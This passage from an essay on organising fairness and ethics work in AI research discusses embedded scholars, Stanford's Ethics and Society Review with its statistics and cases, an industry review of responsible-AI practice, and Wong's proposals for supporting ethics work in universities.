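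Fairness researchers who develop general methods can make the same argument as the network engineers. Someone who invents a correction for any classifier, for example, can say that the lender is responsible for any harm to loan applicants. Following Shilton's reasoning, the lab could pick one lender early and ask what the method would do to its applicants. That gives researchers a concrete case, but somebody has to find the lender and learn how it operates. The lab also has to avoid treating one case as proof that the method works everywhere.

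### Questions at the moment of decision

An embedded scholar can also try to influence research without arguing for particular values. In Erik Fisher's socio-technical integration research, a scholar from the social sciences or humanities works alongside researchers. As the researchers make decisions, the scholar asks them what they are deciding, what they are taking into account, what else they could do and what might follow.

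According to Shilton and Anderson, Fisher wanted scientists' own "latent concerns" to surface. He admitted in 2007 that making decisions more transparent to the people who made them "was necessarily a form of intervention". Intervention is the purpose here, although it would be a problem for an ethnographer who wants to see normal behaviour.

Suppose a student is about to merge two small ethnic groups because her software can handle only two groups in total. The scholar asks what else she could do. She might find a method that accepts more groups, or merge them but report the separate results in an appendix. Either would change the research, whereas merging the groups as planned with a better justification would change only how she talks about it.

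To tell these outcomes apart, the scholar would have to record the student's plan before asking any questions. Even then, the student might have changed her mind without help, so a comparison with similar projects that had no scholar would be more convincing. The method removes one constraint, which is that researchers may not notice they are making a choice. It adds regular conversations, an agreement about access and a scholar who understands the work well enough to ask at the right time. It doesn't supply money or participants, so a student who realises she should interview refused applicants may still be unable to.

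### Grant money held back for ethics

Stanford University has tried to reach researchers who would never invite a scholar into their lab. Its Ethics and Society Review makes an ethics process a condition of funding from a large AI institute at the university. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, explain that existing committees don't do this because US rules direct them to protect research participants and not to consider the long-range effects of applying the results. An algorithm trained on existing records may therefore need no review from these committees.

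Applicants submit a short statement with their proposal, naming the main risks to society and to particular groups and explaining how the research design will reduce them. Bernstein and colleagues give the example of an AI system for keeping students enrolled, which might learn to focus on those easiest to keep rather than those most likely to leave. The researchers could add a colleague who studies marginalised students and test the system across groups.

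The institute chooses the proposals it wants to fund on their merits. A panel from fields such as computer science, anthropology, medicine and philosophy then reads the statements and can raise other risks or suggest collaborators. The institute releases the money once the process is complete, but still makes the final decision if the panel recommends against a project.

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for at least one further exchange with the researchers on all the large grants and 29 per cent of the small ones. In a later survey, 58 per cent of researchers said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. Researchers would probably be much less willing to repeat many other grant requirements. People from outside the review and the funding programme conducted the follow-up interviews, which should have made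 it easier for researchers to criticise the review.

The 58 per cent is still a weaker result than it sounds, because researchers could say that the review had influenced the design whether they had added a paragraph about risks or replaced their dataset. To find out what changed, somebody would need to compare the original proposals with what the labs did over the next two or three years.

By November 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals, worth more than $67 million, from over 250 researchers, according to a submission to the NSF by Stanford HAI (2024) and the review's organisers. They describe one case in which the review clearly led to more than a completed form. A team planned an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, and realised while preparing its statement that someone could use it to design poisons. The panel wanted stronger safeguards than the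 team had proposed. The researchers consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, decided that existing guidance was inadequate and asked the panel for more help. The panel then began to develop a framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

Bias came up in 80 per cent of the projects, but the exclusion of affected communities came up in only 26 per cent. The difference may be reasonable, since nearly every AI project uses data and many have no obvious community to consult. Researchers and reviewers might also notice a skewed dataset more readily than a failure to consult the people affected.

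The review makes researchers think about these problems before the paper is finished, which is when conference impact statements usually ask about them. Researchers have to write and revise a statement, and the university has to recruit and coordinate a panel. If a lab promises to consult refused loan applicants, it also has to find them and pay for the work. The review could therefore lead to a series of quick focus groups unless the funder adds money and time for the promises the review encourages. The organisers urged the NSF to ask all its applicants about potential harms, but five months later the agency announced the new priorities that led to the grant terminations.

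### What companies changed after 2023

Companies have gone further than most university labs in giving people formal responsibility for fairness. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of this kind of work published between 2019 and August 2025. The review excludes studies that covered only academic researchers, so its findings apply to university labs only by analogy.

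In the earlier studies, many practitioners had never tested a model for fairness. Those who had tested one usually did so because one person cared or a scandal had broken out. Some found biases "by happenstance" or began a check after a chat at the water cooler. From 2023 on, studies more often described specialist jobs, standard testing procedures and regular use of toolkits. Some teams now looked for bias while they were still deciding what to predict. The car-loan company's team had never explicitly discussed ethics at that stage. Testing had become a habit for some developers, especially where employers helped them learn the tools.

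These changes removed constraints. A specialist doesn't have to ask permission to spend an afternoon on fairness, and a procedure means nobody has to start the argument again for each model. But the changes also created work, because staff had to adapt general checklists to their own products, fit them into existing software and agree on who was responsible for what.

More than 120 of the 161 papers still reported a lack of expertise, and more than 120 reported that companies gave the work too little support. Over 100 found the guidance too abstract to apply. Fairness teams often had to fit into a product team's timetable, which left time only for superficial checks. Companies consulted users more than before, but mostly after settling the main features and through intermediaries such as user-experience researchers. Users could therefore report problems with a product but had little say in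 whether it should exist.

Practitioners also worried that their work was turning into box-ticking. Deng and colleagues compare this with what happened after the United States passed laws against workplace discrimination. Employers set up personnel procedures, and courts accepted such procedures as evidence of good faith even where little else had changed. If a completed form gives a company legal protection, the company has less reason to care whether the form improves the model.

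The review gives much stronger evidence that procedures spread than that models became fairer. It mostly compares different people at different times, and only two of the 161 studies ran controlled experiments. One study interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they thought people were taking AI ethics more seriously, but that is a change in attitudes rather than evidence of fairer models. Microsoft makes a fairness toolkit, and five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, though they are not complacent about the results.

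### What could carry over to a university

A small university lab probably resembles a start-up more than a large technology company. Deng and colleagues report that start-ups found it particularly hard to support this work because they were trying to survive and had no specialist teams. A lab of six doctoral students can't appoint its own fairness officer. A department could employ one to serve 20 labs, but that person would know each project less well than Shilton knew the projects at CENS.

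Training and shared procedures should transfer more easily. A lab could keep tested code for comparing groups, with notes on when each metric makes sense, so new students don't have to work it out again. This would be especially useful in a university, where students graduate and take their knowledge with them. But somebody has to maintain the code, and that work rarely counts towards a doctorate.

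The motives are harder to reproduce. Companies often acted because of regulation, customers or their reputation, while most university labs don't sell a product and may face none of these pressures directly. Funders and examiners have more influence over these labs. But academics don't have to stop a fairness study for a product launch, so they may be able to use the same procedures more thoroughly.

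### Support for the people who do the work

Wong (2025) argues in *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* that researchers have produced plenty of ethics tools and should now try to change the organisations that use them. The article opens with Francine, a designer at a software company who learned that a client was involved in harming migrant families. She and a colleague wrote a letter objecting to helping the client. Her manager was sympathetic, but a senior executive essentially told them to do their jobs, and the company hired a contractor instead. Francine had already recognised the problem, so another tool for spotting ethical problems would not have helped her.

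Wong writes mainly about American companies but thinks that the ideas may also apply to academic research. They would remove different constraints and create different kinds of work:

| Proposal | What it might look like in a university | Constraint it removes | Articulation work it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redesign routine processes | A thesis committee asks about affected groups before it approves a topic | Students raise the question too late | Committees have to agree on what to ask and learn to judge the answers |
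| Build communities of practice | Students from several labs meet to share contacts and methods | One student has to solve every problem alone | Somebody has to organise the group and replace members who graduate |
| Recognise invisible work | Annual reviews count the months spent arranging access to participants | Such work does nothing for a career | Researchers have to document it, and reviewers have to value it |
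| Use existing rules and standards | A lab adds fairness questions to a privacy assessment it already has to complete | A separate fairness process has no authority | Fairness and privacy staff have to coordinate |

These proposals haven't been tested as a programme, and the examples behind them are modest. Researchers who asked company teams to play a game about the harms of AI concluded that the game was unlikely to change products directly but might help critics find one another. The Ethics Pathways activity helps academic researchers list the people and resources they could draw on, but it doesn't provide any that are missing.

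Wong also warns that making this work visible can be risky for the people who do it. A professor who wants credit for fairness work might normally put it in the title of a grant, but after the American terminations might prefer to describe it as testing whether a model is accurate for everyone. That could protect the project, but it would also make the work harder for a student elsewhere to find and learn from.

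Any of these measures could also give computer scientists more control over fairness research. Fahimi and colleagues feared that computing departments would take over the methods of social science and keep most of the money. Wong similarly argues that standards and policies can define a value as a matter for engineers, lawyers or designers, and so determine whose expertise counts. If a university defines fairness as a property of software, for example, it will probably fill its new fairness post with a programmer who has some training in interviewing rather than with a social scientist.

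Shilton's position at CENS offered some protection against this. She had a grant for work on ethics, her own dissertation to write and supervisors outside computing, so her career did not depend entirely on being useful to the engineers. A fairness project could offer its social scientists similar protection by giving them their own budget and the right to publish findings that the computer scientists dislike. The two groups would have to negotiate more often and some projects would take longer, but a sociologist who controls the interview budget can still conduct interviews when work on the model is behind schedule.
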